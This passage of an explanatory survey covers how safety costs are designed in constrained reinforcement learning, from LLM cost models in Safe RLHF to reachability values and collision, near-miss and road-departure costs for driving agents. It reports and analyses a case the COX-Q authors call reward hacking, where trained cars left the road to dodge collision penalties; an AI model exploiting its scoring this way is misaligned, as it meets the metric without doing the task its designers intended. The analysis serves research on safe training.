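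*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how the cost model learns. For each prompt, people say which of two responses is safer and whether each is safe or unsafe. If c is the cost and σ is a function that converts any number to a probability, the training loss for a pair is:

−log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × c(first)) − log σ(s₂ × c(second))

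The sign s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank the responses, and the other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. A score of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% probability that people would call the response unsafe.

These scores can be negative, which causes the same trouble as a signed distance. With a limit of zero on the average, four harmless responses that score −1 offset one harmful response that scores 4. An indicator of harm would count one violation in five responses.

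*Safe RLHF* (2023) assigns the cost model's score for the whole response to the last token and gives every other token zero. A 300-token response therefore has 299 zeros, and the cost critic has to learn which tokens mattered. The program also penalizes the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and splits this penalty equally between the reward and the cost. The cost signal for each token therefore includes drift as well as harm, but the multiplier responds only to a moving average of the harm scores.

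*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training lowered the harm scores of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. But a learned cost model produced those scores, so they miss any kind of harm that the cost model can't detect.

Later work has mostly changed the constraint or the training method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. None of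 these changes, as the paper describes them, spreads the harm score over the tokens.

Differencing could turn a late harm label into per-step costs if a network could predict the final harm score from a partial response. Each step's cost would be the change in that prediction. Suppose a response quotes dangerous instructions and then explains why nobody should follow them. The quotation would raise the predicted harm and receive a positive cost. The explanation might lower it and receive a negative cost, as the robot did when it turned away from the oil. The people who label the response would still decide whether the explanation makes it harmless.

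## Should costs be added up, or only the worst moment counted?

A CMDP adds up an agent's costs, so a robot can make up for a few steps in the oil by staying out of it for the rest of the episode. But a car that hits a pedestrian can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. For harms like this, a designer may want to require that every moment be safe, which engineers call a hard constraint.

In theory, a budget of zero expresses the same requirement, but CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both struggled to meet it. Also, a cost of zero at one moment doesn't mean the agent can avoid harm at the next.

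### When it is already too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, in a lane too narrow for it to swerve. It can brake at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance is:

speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

At 20 m from the obstacle, an indicator cost for collisions is still 0, but a collision is already unavoidable. Even with full braking, the car will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

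Checking a few steps ahead may not be enough either. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that plans five steps ahead in an emergency braking task. Its early plans end before the danger begins, so they don't account for it. By the fourth step the car is braking as hard as it can, but it can no longer avoid the violation.

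In the example above, the car can't stop in time whenever speed² / 16 is greater than its distance from the obstacle in metres. The forbidden set therefore extends beyond the obstacle to a zone in front of it, which is about 6 m long at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s and 56 m at 30 m/s.

The zone must be even longer for a policy that brakes weakly. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it will crash if it starts braking 40 m away, although a better policy would not. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of states that are safe under a particular policy from the set that are safe under at least one policy. As an agent trains, the first set typically grows towards the second.

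### The worst moment of the best future

To find the states from which harm is unavoidable, a program can use a signed distance h that is positive inside the hazard and negative outside it. For the car, h is −20 when it is 20 m short of the obstacle. If a simulator lets the car pass into the obstacle, h is 5 when it is 5 m past the edge. The reachability value is the worst signed distance along the best available future:

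V(s) = minimum over policies of the maximum over future steps of h

The maximum picks out the worst moment under a given policy, and the minimum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If the car starts braking 30 m away, it can stop 5 m short, so V is −5. If it starts 20 m away, it will overshoot by 5 m, so V is +5. A positive value means that no policy can avoid the hazard.

The idea comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Traditional methods compute V on a grid of states, and the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, engineers have used them in practice on systems with at most six such quantities. Newer methods learn V from experience with this update:

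V(s) ← (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′))

Here s′ is the next state after the safest action. A cost critic adds the present cost to the future cost, while this update mostly keeps the worse of the two. The term with 1 − γ makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. Without it, the equation would be V(s) = max(h(s), V(s′)), and a network that gave every state the same very high value would satisfy it.

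The next table runs the update for the car with full braking, one-second steps and γ = 0.9. Every estimate starts at h.

| State | Start (h) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 m short, at 20 m/s | −20 | −5.6 | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| B: 4 m short, at 12 m/s | −4 | 3.2 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| C: 4 m past the edge, at 4 m/s | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| D: 5 m past the edge, stopped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

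In round 1, for instance, B's value becomes 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.2. The warning reaches B after one round and A after two, although the car has not yet hit anything in either state.

The true value is 5 in all four states. The estimates are lower because the update mixes in the present distance, which can never be worse than the worst moment. The error therefore always makes a state look safer than it is. With γ = 0.8, the estimate for A settles at about −1.6, so the program would wrongly classify A as safe. With γ = 0.99, it settles at 4.65. γ must be even closer to 1 if the time steps are shorter, because more updates then separate A from the collision.

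El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They point out that earlier learning rules changed the meaning of the value in order to converge. Their own rule multiplies later distances by a discount factor, which shrinks them without changing their sign. In the car example, an update of this kind would be V(s) ← max(h(s), γ × V(s′)), which gives A a value of 2.56 even at γ = 0.8. FISOR, FOCAL and the emergency-driving method, all described below, use the older update.

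### Why a learned total is rarely zero

The total cost and the reachability value would identify the same safe states if a program could calculate both exactly. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that the two differ when a neural network estimates them.

The total cost of a safe state is zero, the lowest possible total, but a network rarely outputs exactly zero. The designer therefore has to set a small positive threshold for what counts as safe. Zheng and colleagues used 0.001 in a small navigation task with two hazards. With that threshold, an ordinary error of 0.01 makes a safe state look unsafe. The reachability value can be negative or positive. If V is −5 m, the estimate can be wrong by 4 m and still have the right sign, so errors matter mainly near the boundary. In the navigation task, the reachability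 value closely matched the true safe region, while the total cost marked much of that region as unsafe.

Their method, FISOR, is one of the three offline algorithms that Xue and colleagues later combined with costs written by a language model. It learns only from recordings, in three steps:

1. Estimate the reachability value of each state and action.
2. Estimate rewards separately.
3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions selectively. In states where V is at most zero, it imitates only actions that keep the agent safe, and favours those with high rewards. In the other states, it ignores reward and favours actions that make the worst violation as small as possible.

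The program fits V to the recorded actions rather than searching every possible action for the safest, because its estimates for actions that nobody took may be badly wrong. It gives the safer recorded actions nine times as much weight. Suppose half of the recorded drivers in some state braked, with a worst moment of −5, and half didn't, with a worst moment of +5. The fitted value is −4, close to that of the safer action. But if only one driver in ten braked, the fitted value is 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A state that has a safe action can therefore look unsafe because few of the recorded drivers took it.

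Zheng and colleagues tested their argument by using the total cost to decide which states were safe, on eight tasks from the Bullet-Safety-Gym simulator. On average, the scaled reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the scaled cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12. Most agents became too cautious to do the task, and two exceeded the cost limit. The results strongly support their argument on these tasks, especially because both versions learned from the same safety labels.

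### What a 0-or-1 label leaves out

The benchmark supplies only an ordinary cost, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 wherever the cost was zero and to 25 wherever it was positive. These labels do not measure distance. The value can still indicate whether a violation is avoidable, but it loses other information.

The value no longer measures the margin, so a car that can stop 1 m short of an obstacle has the same value as one that can stop 50 m short. It doesn't measure severity either. From 20 m away, full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 9 m/s, but h is 25 at impact with or without braking. Braking lowers the value only because it delays the impact, and later violations are discounted more.

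If a violation is certain in n steps, the update gives:

V = 26 × γⁿ − 1

At γ = 0.99, this is positive up to 324 steps before the violation and negative before that. If the unsafe label were 1 instead of 25, the formula would be 2 × γⁿ − 1, and the warning would begin only 68 steps ahead. The choice of 25 therefore affects how early the program detects unavoidable harm. Zheng and colleagues chose it, however, because their method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero.

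### How safe were the agents?

The Safety-Gymnasium part of the benchmark scales rewards and costs as Xue and colleagues did, so a scaled cost of 1 equals the limit of 10 per episode. Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with several methods that limit total cost, including CDT, which generates actions to match a target reward and a target cost.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* repeats the comparison with a new method called FOCAL. These are the averages over nine tasks in each paper:

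| Method | Reward and cost, 2024 | Reward and cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.50, 4.31 | 0.61, 3.65 |
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.33, 0.39 |
| FOCAL | not yet published | 0.47, 0.39 |

The two columns cover slightly different tasks, because the newer paper has two more speed-limit tasks in place of two box-pushing ones.

FISOR's average scaled cost was 0.35, less than a tenth of CDT's, but that is still a total cost of 3.5 per episode. Zheng and colleagues aimed for zero violations, yet by "safe on every task" they mean only that FISOR's average cost stayed within the limit. Its cost was zero on the three speed-limit tasks but 8.9 per episode on the harder box-pushing task. Its reward was also lower than CDT's, and on two of the nine tasks CDT got a higher reward while staying within the limit.

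*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps FISOR's reachability update and its labels of −1 and 25, but changes how the policy learns from them. FISOR weights recorded actions by an exponential function of their estimated advantage, which greatly magnifies errors. The paper's method, FOCAL, instead adjusts its actions toward those with better estimates, while staying close to the recorded ones. It also tries a narrower range of actions when V is close to zero. This raised the average reward by 0.14 with no increase in cost. FOCAL completed 1,000 steps of a walking task in 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 for FISOR.

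The gain didn't extend to driving. On nine tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, FOCAL and FISOR earned about the same reward (0.35 and 0.36), but FOCAL's scaled cost was 0.70 and FISOR's was 0.25. According to the paper, the benchmark measures average cost per episode and does not test whether every state was safe. A low average on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method satisfies a hard constraint.

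### Turning the safe set back into a cost

A designer can also use the worst moment to define a cost and then add up that cost as usual. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car that must swerve round an obstacle on a slippery road.

Their signed distance h combines the gap between the car and the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to spinning. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres in a real car, and the researchers expanded the recordings to about 4.4 million samples. From these they learned V, and then defined the cost as:

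c = V / ε, but never below 0 or above 1

The constant ε sets how quickly the cost rises. In the braking example, with V in metres and ε = 10, a car travelling at 20 m/s would have a cost of 0 at 30 m from the obstacle, 0.5 at 20 m and 1 at 15 m. A collision indicator would be 0 at all three distances. The new cost begins when harm becomes unavoidable, so training the cost critic doesn't require linking a collision to the earlier moment when the car should have braked. Jiang and colleagues kept the cost graded because an indicator would assign the same cost to slight and severe departures from the safe set.

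They limited the discounted total of this cost to 1 and trained the policy with a Lagrangian method. For comparison, they trained another policy on a cost based only on the present value of h. Both policies avoided the obstacle in all ten runs. The policy trained on the reachability cost also returned to its lane and reached the target every time, while the other did so in seven runs.

The result is encouraging but doesn't show that looking ahead prevents more collisions. A difference of three runs could be chance. The reward also penalized collisions, so the agent had a reason to avoid the obstacle regardless of the cost signal.

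Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy in a real car at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control switched off. The policy swerved more smoothly than a conventional planning system, with a peak steering angle of 5° instead of 11° and about half the peak sideways speed. The test shows that the policy can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost, because the two systems differed in many other ways.

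### What the worst moment leaves out

When harm is unavoidable, an agent should still keep it as small as possible. Suppose the robot starts at the centre of the oil patch, 1 m from the edge. It can drive straight out in four steps or stay for 100. Its worst moment is at a depth of 1 m in both cases, so the reachability value gives it no reason to leave. An indicator cost adds up to about 4 if the robot leaves and 100 if it stays.

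Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for adding costs up because an agent that minimises only its worst violation can commit any number of smaller ones without penalty. Such an agent also gets a weak learning signal, since an improvement that doesn't affect the worst moment leaves the value unchanged. A total reflects both how often the agent fails and how badly.

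The two rules can recommend opposite actions. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 per step where it is, and the only way out takes three steps at a cost of 10 each. An agent that minimises the worst moment will stay forever, because 1 is less than 10. An agent that minimises the discounted total will leave, because with γ = 0.99 staying costs 100 and leaving costs about 30. Leaving is sensible if a cost of 10 represents mild overheating, but if it represents a fatal injury, adding up the costs gives the wrong answer unless the designer makes that injury cost far more than 10.

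Discounting also affects the agent's choice. At γ = 0.9, the total cost is only 10 for staying and about 27 for leaving, so the agent would stay. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic task, minimising the total will bring the agent back to safety whenever a return is possible, provided γ is close enough to 1.

Chance creates another problem for the worst moment. If a car's brakes fail once in a million attempts, a collision is possible from almost any position on the road, and a strict rule would forbid driving. Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, therefore estimates the probability p that even a very safe policy will reach a violation. It learns p much as a safety critic does, then uses it to set the weights in training:

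weight on reward = 1 − p

weight on total cost = λ × (1 − p) + p

If p is 0, this is ordinary Lagrangian training with a limit of zero. If p is 1, the agent ignores reward and only tries to reduce total cost. RESPO also multiplies costs by 1 − p when it updates λ, so unavoidable harm does not keep raising the penalty.

In simulated tasks, RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the constrained methods, with few or no violations. On a button-pressing task, an earlier method that counts only the worst moment earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues replaced the total with the worst moment but kept the estimate of p, costs became very high. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

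This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, whose agents did worse with total cost, but the two studies used the total for different purposes. Zheng and colleagues used it to decide which states were safe, where small errors around zero do the most damage. RESPO uses p for that decision and the total to choose actions. The comparison in the RESPO paper may also understate how well the worst-moment approach works, because the paper defines h as zero in every safe state. The value then can't be negative, which removes the margin for error that Zheng and colleagues rely on.

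FISOR's own results show how much behaviour in unsafe states matters. When Zheng and colleagues stopped training it to reduce violations in those states, its average scaled cost on six tasks rose from 0.53 to 4.09.

A designer can also guard against some harms more strictly than others. In one of Ganai and colleagues' tests, two drones had to pass through a tunnel under hard constraints against hitting the walls or coming within 0.5 m of each other. They were also supposed to stay within 0.8 m of each other to communicate, but they could break this soft constraint for a while. With RESPO, the drones never hit the walls, and they went through one at a time, breaking the soft constraint in the middle of the flight.

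### When does a limit on the total certify safety?

An ordinary budget limits average cost and doesn't prove that any particular state is safe. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, work out when a limit on the total can do so. The cost must have a lower bound, and it must be at least some fixed amount k in every unsafe state. A state is then certainly not unsafe if its expected discounted total is below:

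k + γ × (lowest expected total from any state)

This is because an unsafe state adds at least k immediately, and later costs can't lower the total by more than the second term allows. For an indicator, k is 1 and the lowest total is at least 0, so a threshold of 1 is enough. Negative costs make the condition much stricter. If safe states can have a cost of −1, the lowest total at γ = 0.99 may be −100, and the threshold falls to −98.

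This certifies only the present moment. A car with an expected total of 0.5 has not crashed yet, but it may be one second away from a likely crash. For an indicator, a violation within K steps adds at least γᴷ to the discounted total, which gives a limit on the risk:

Pr(violation within K steps) ≤ expected total / γᴷ

At γ = 0.99, an expected discounted total of 0.01 limits the risk over 100 steps to 2.7%. Over 500 steps, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which doesn't limit the risk at all.

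Curi and colleagues obtain a guarantee for K steps by also requiring the expected total cost to fall from one step to the next in every safe state, and to fall faster the further it is above its minimum. If the total is low enough, the agent then stays safe for K steps with high probability. They don't promise safety forever, because unbounded random disturbances will eventually push many systems out of any safe region.

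A plain indicator can't meet this extra condition unless the risk is already zero. In a safe state its cost is 0, so the expected total is γ times the expected total at the next step. The next total is therefore larger on average, but the condition requires it to be smaller. Meeting the condition takes a shaped cost that is positive in safe states that still carry some risk.

These guarantees also depend on knowing the expected total, which a cost critic only estimates. Yang and colleagues warn that such methods can lose their strict guarantees because of neural networks' errors. Curi and colleagues allow for uncertainty about how the system moves by requiring the total to stay below the threshold under every model that is plausible given the data. When the agent proposes an action that fails this test, their filter replaces it with the closest action that passes.

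## How do driving agents price collisions, near misses and rule breaking?

On one trip, a car can hit somebody, nearly hit somebody, leave the road, or drive on the wrong side of it. Whoever trains a driving agent has to decide what cost to assign to each of these and whether they all count towards the same budget.

Most researchers penalise collisions and little else. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its tables list about 70 papers that penalise collisions, nine that penalise leaving the road and seven that penalise breaking traffic rules, such as running a red light. Two penalise a short time to collision, and one penalises letting a pedestrian inside a safety buffer. These penalties are part of the reward. Recent work on constrained agents includes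 more of these events in the cost signal, and often combines 0-or-1 costs with graded ones.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is how long two road users have until they hit each other if both carry on as they are:

TTC = gap / closing speed

If a car travels at 20 m/s and the car 30 m ahead travels at 15 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision (TTC) is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. If the gap isn't shrinking, the cars won't collide at their current speeds and the formula doesn't apply. *hia-gat* (2026), a model for predicting risk on motorways, therefore calculates TTC only for pairs of vehicles that are getting closer.

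A short time to collision (TTC) signals danger, but researchers use different thresholds. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) treats anything below 4 seconds as a concern, while the intersection agent in *BAP-SRL* incurs no risk cost until TTC falls below 1.5 seconds.

TTC also leaves out severity. A car 6 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s has a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and so does a car 30 m behind and closing at 20 m/s. To avoid a collision, the first driver has to brake at about 1.3 m/s², which is gentle, and the second at about 6.7 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

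### Near misses in place of collisions

The case for using near misses is that collisions are too rare to learn from. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, note that even the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers over millions of miles, contains only hundreds of crashes. A crash label also applies to the whole recording, so it doesn't show when the danger began. Simulated driving has a milder version of the problem. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, based the cost on closeness to other vehicles because collisions are rare in short simulations, while close passes are common enough to measure.

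TTC can be inaccurate because it assumes constant speed and direction. *HERMES* (2026) points out that road users at urban intersections often turn, yield and brake. TTC is also sensitive to small errors in position. If two cars are 3 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, a 1 m error changes the TTC from 1.5 seconds to 1 or 2.

The constant-speed assumption fails most clearly in tailgating. If two cars are travelling 5 m apart at 30 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the follower has no TTC cost. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower takes a second to react, the gap by then is 1 m and a crash is about an eighth of a second away. A cost based on the best available manoeuvre, like the one Jiang and colleagues used for emergency swerving, at least accounts for whether the car can still avoid what is in front of it.

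Minimum distance from other cars can be a misleading measure of safety, because an agent can drive closer to them and still collide less often. Tomashevskiy gave an ordinary driving agent a filter that replaces risky actions and tested it on four simulated tasks. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. In the tests with moderately changing traffic, the minimum distance also fell on every task, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 when merging.

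Li, Zhong and colleagues try to avoid such assumptions by training a risk score on comparisons, for instance that a moment just before a crash is more dangerous than an earlier one. The score gave better warnings than the usual measures on two sets of recorded driving. But when a score only ranks moments, two moments scored 3 need not be as bad as one scored 6, so a limit on the total would mean very little.

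### Probability times harm

*BAP-SRL* trains a car to cross an intersection in CARLA while a cyclist runs a red light, one vehicle follows 1 m behind and another drives alongside. For each of these three road users, the car has two costs:

collision cost = 50 if the car hits that road user, and 0 otherwise

risk cost = 5 × P × H

P stands for the probability of a collision and depends only on TTC:

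P = (1 − TTC / 1.5)² if TTC is at most 1.5 seconds, and 0 otherwise

At 0.75 seconds P is 0.25, and at 0.3 seconds it is 0.64. The designers chose this curve, so a P of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of such moments end in a crash.

H is the potential harm, which the paper defines as the sudden change in the car's own velocity if the two collided:

H = (other's mass / combined mass) × relative speed

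This formula does account for severity. For two cars of equal mass, H is 2 m/s at a closing speed of 4 m/s and 10 m/s at a closing speed of 20 m/s, even if the TTC is the same. But H measures the change in the car's own velocity, so it can miss harm to the person the car hits. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s is about to hit a cyclist who crosses its path at 6 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The relative speed is 11.7 m/s, but the collision would change the car's velocity by only 0.66 m/s and the cyclist's by 11 m/s. If another car of equal mass instead bumped the first from behind at a closing speed of 2 m/s, the first car's velocity would change by 1 m/s. At the same TTC, the risk cost is therefore higher for the gentle bump than for hitting the cyclist.

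The method partly makes up for this by setting the same collision cost for everyone and giving the cyclist priority in training. The training procedure multiplies each constraint's penalty by a weight between 0 and 1, which rises when the constraint has been hard to satisfy or the current action looks riskier than usual. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1 and no immediate danger, the weight is about 0.5 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the vehicle alongside and 0.12 for the one behind.

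Each of the six costs has its own budget. The three collision budgets are 0.1 per episode, and each collision incurs a cost of 50, so the car may hit each road user in one of every 500 episodes, or 0.2%. The trained car exceeded all three limits. In 100 test episodes, it hit the cyclist in 2%, the vehicle behind in 3% and the vehicle alongside in 4%. Its total of 9% was still the lowest of the methods tested, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 23%.

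The risk budgets are 100 for one road user and 20 for each of the other two. If they are listed in the same order as the paper's other settings, the looser budget of 100 is for the cyclist.

### A weighted sum

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train several cars to merge from a slip road into traffic that includes human-like drivers. Each car has one cost at each step:

c = w₁ × collision + w₂ × closeness

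The collision term is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The closeness term is a weighted sum of 1 / TTC (time to collision) for the nearest vehicles in front and behind, and includes only vehicles whose gap to the car is shrinking. Before weighting, a TTC of 6 seconds adds 0.17 per step, 1.5 seconds adds 0.67 and half a second adds 2.

Unlike P in *BAP-SRL*, this term can grow almost without limit. If all the weights were 1, a single step half a second from a crash would add twice as much cost as the crash itself. The term also has a minimum while a vehicle is closing, because the formula caps TTC before inverting it. If the cap were 10 seconds, any closing vehicle would add at least 0.1 per step, however far away it was, and this cost would drop to zero as soon as the speeds matched.

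Each car has a budget of 75 for its discounted total. To leave room for error, the program accepts a policy update only if it predicts a total of at most 65. Because the budget limits only the sum, a car could in principle crash in every episode and still meet it by keeping its distance until the crash, unless the collision weight is above 75.

In dense traffic, 4.7% of episodes with CARGO contained a crash, compared with 10.7% for the best of the other methods. But all the cars merged in only 31% of CARGO's episodes. In many of the others, the cars neither crashed nor finished.

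### Does a lower risk score mean fewer crashes?

Both papers report near-miss measures as well as collisions, so we can check how well the two agree. Among the seven constrained methods in *BAP-SRL*, those with lower average risk always had lower collision rates, apart from ties. But average risk ranged only from 0.48 to 0.63 while collision rates ranged from 9% to 46%, so a small difference in risk could correspond to a large difference in collision rate.

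In the merging experiments, crash rates matched the share of steps with a low time to collision less closely. In dense traffic, two of the methods that Teng and colleagues used for comparison had a time to collision below the safety threshold on 5.1% and 5.3% of steps, but the first crashed in 10.7% of episodes and the second in 33.3%.

Neither paper tests its cost design. *BAP-SRL* does not include a version without the collision cost or one without the risk cost, and its reward also penalises both collisions and the same risk. Teng and colleagues keep the cost fixed and vary other components, such as the method of enforcing the budget. Replacing that method with a Lagrangian one raised the crash rate in light traffic from 2% to 22.7%.

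*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) isolates the effect of the collision signal by comparing versions of a planner that have the same architecture and differ only in the collision signal used in training. The planner learns to rank possible paths and doesn't use constrained reinforcement learning. When the signal covered several predicted futures, including unlikely but dangerous ones, the average collision rate fell from 0.12% to 0.07%, and the planned paths moved slightly further from the human drivers' paths. The result suggests that looking beyond the single most likely future helps, but the rates are so low that a few collisions could account for the difference.

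### Three designs that failed in trials

The most direct evidence on how to set costs for driving agents comes from an appendix to the COX-Q paper, where Li and colleagues describe the designs they tried before choosing one. They report what they saw in trials of the rejected designs but publish no numbers for them.

The researchers' car had to overtake on a motorway or turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. It earned a reward for each metre travelled and 30 for reaching the goal. Its steering and acceleration were limited to realistic values, and it could change its action only every quarter of a second, so it often had to begin avoiding a collision several actions in advance.

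First, they let episodes continue after an unsafe event, which filled the stored data with long, useless stretches off the road.

Second, they penalized collisions more than lesser violations, as many driving studies do. The car learned to drive off the road, which carried a lower penalty, instead of learning to avoid collisions. This problem was worst when avoiding the collision took a series of actions.

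Third, Li and colleagues used time to collision (TTC) and a risk field around each vehicle to warn the agent earlier. The agents learned faster at first but ended up worse than those trained on the simplest cost. Li and colleagues suggest that such measures cover only some kinds of collision and may discourage the agent from exploring other safe ways to drive. That is plausible, but the agents also had plenty of real accidents to learn from. An unsafe event occurred about once every 90 to 700 training steps, depending on the method and scenario, so the early warning would soon have stopped being useful but would still have biased the agent.

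The final design assigns a cost of 10 each to a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and leaving the planned route. The first three also end the episode. The budget is 0.01, which permits one such event in 1,000 episodes. In 2,000 test episodes per scenario, the COX-Q agent collided 99 times when overtaking, 12 times at the intersection and 21 times at the T-junction, but left the road only 4, 2 and 0 times. Equal costs did not lead the agent to leave the road often to avoid collisions, but there are no results for unequal costs to compare these counts with.

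### When is it worth leaving the road?

Suppose a collision costs 10 and leaving the road costs 1. A car will collide with probability p if it stays on the road, and will certainly avoid the collision if it leaves. Staying has an expected cost of 10p, so on cost alone the car should leave whenever p is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the cost of leaving the road divided by the cost of a collision. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 100%, and the car never lowers its expected cost by leaving.

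The reward shifts this threshold. Suppose the car can still earn 40 by finishing the trip and a collision ends the episode. If leaving the road ends it too, the car prefers to leave when:

−λ > 40 × (1 − p) − 10 × λ × p

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the car can instead rejoin the road and finish, the left side becomes 40 − λ. The car then leaves when the risk of a crash is above these values:

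| λ | Leaving ends the episode | The car can rejoin and finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 2% |
| 10 | 36% | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | 10% |

When leaving ends the episode, the lost reward deters the car at first, but this effect weakens as λ grows, and λ keeps growing as long as the agent exceeds its budget. With a budget as strict as 0.01, which none of the agents met in testing, the threshold would drift towards 10%.

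### A fault, or the intended ranking?

Li and colleagues call the escape off the road reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. But the penalty for a collision is ten times the penalty for leaving the road. If a crash is likely and the verge is empty, an agent that swerves onto the verge is following the designer's ranking of harms, and a careful human driver would do the same.

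Leaving the road to avoid a collision is a fault if the car could have avoided both. Suppose a skilled driver in the same traffic would crash 2% of the time. With a cost of 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road, staying on the road has an expected cost of 0.2, so it is the better choice. A half-trained agent that crashes 60% of the time has an expected cost of 6 if it stays, so it leaves. Leaving ends the episode, so the agent gets little further practice at avoiding the collision. It may therefore never learn the best policy, which is to stay on the road, even though the costs rank the outcomes correctly. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' description of cars that left the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

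The size of a cost can also be wrong. If leaving the road has a fixed cost of 1, driving onto a crowded pavement costs the same as driving onto an empty verge, unless hitting a pedestrian there carries its own cost.

A designer could tell these cases apart by rewinding the simulator to a few seconds before the agent left the road and letting a competent driving program take over. If the program usually stays on the road without crashing, the agent has a learning problem. If the program usually crashes, leaving the road was probably the right choice.

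Assigning the same cost to a collision and to leaving the road removes the incentive to choose whichever costs less, but it misrepresents how harmful each is. A car that is about to crash gains nothing by steering onto an empty verge, because both outcomes cost 10. It also gains nothing by slowing down before the impact, because a collision costs 10 at any speed. Equal costs are therefore easier to defend as a training aid than as a measure of harm.

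### One sum or separate budgets?

The four recent designs differ in how they combine harms:

| Design | Collision | Near miss | Leaving the road or lane | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BAP-SRL* | 50 | 5 × P × H | No cost | Six, two per road user |
| Teng and colleagues | Weight × 1 | Weight × 1 / TTC | No cost | One per car |
| Overtaking agent | 5 | Risk field | 5 | One |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | No cost | 10 | One |

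The overtaking agent's results in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) show that a total cost can hide how often an agent crashes. In light traffic, the agent had no collisions in 100 trials, yet its average cost was 8.2, all from the risk field and lane violations. In dense traffic, its average cost was 17.8 and it avoided collisions in 91.6% of episodes. A rival method, CVPO, had a similar average cost of 18.5 but avoided collisions in only 55.8%. If each collision adds 5 once, collisions account for about 0.4 of the 17.8 and 2.2 of the 18.5. The risk field makes up much of the rest, and a crash that ends an episode early also stops risk costs from accumulating.

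When collisions and road departures are added into a single cost, their weights determine how the agent can trade one for the other. If a collision costs 10, leaving the road costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, the agent may crash in 1% of episodes, leave the road in 10%, or mix the two. It will choose whichever mixture earns the most reward. A designer who wants at most one crash in 1,000 episodes has to cut the budget to 0.01, which also limits road departures to 1% of episodes, whether or not the designer needs that stricter limit.

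Separate budgets remove this link. The designer can allow crashes in 0.1% of episodes and road departures in 5%, with a separate multiplier for each limit. The size of each cost no longer affects what is permitted, because doubling a cost and its budget leaves the same policies feasible. The agent can still escape onto the verge, but once it does so in more than 5% of episodes, the multiplier for leaving the road starts to rise. This limits the behaviour Li and colleagues saw without treating all harms as equal.

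However, each budget needs its own cost critic and enough events to measure, and checking a limit of 0.1% takes thousands of episodes. The limits can also conflict. With a cyclist ahead and another vehicle 1 m behind, braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist but raises the risk of being hit from behind. *BAP-SRL* examined PPO-Lagrangian in this situation and found that some pairs of constraints often pushed the policy in opposite directions, so their corrections partly cancelled out.

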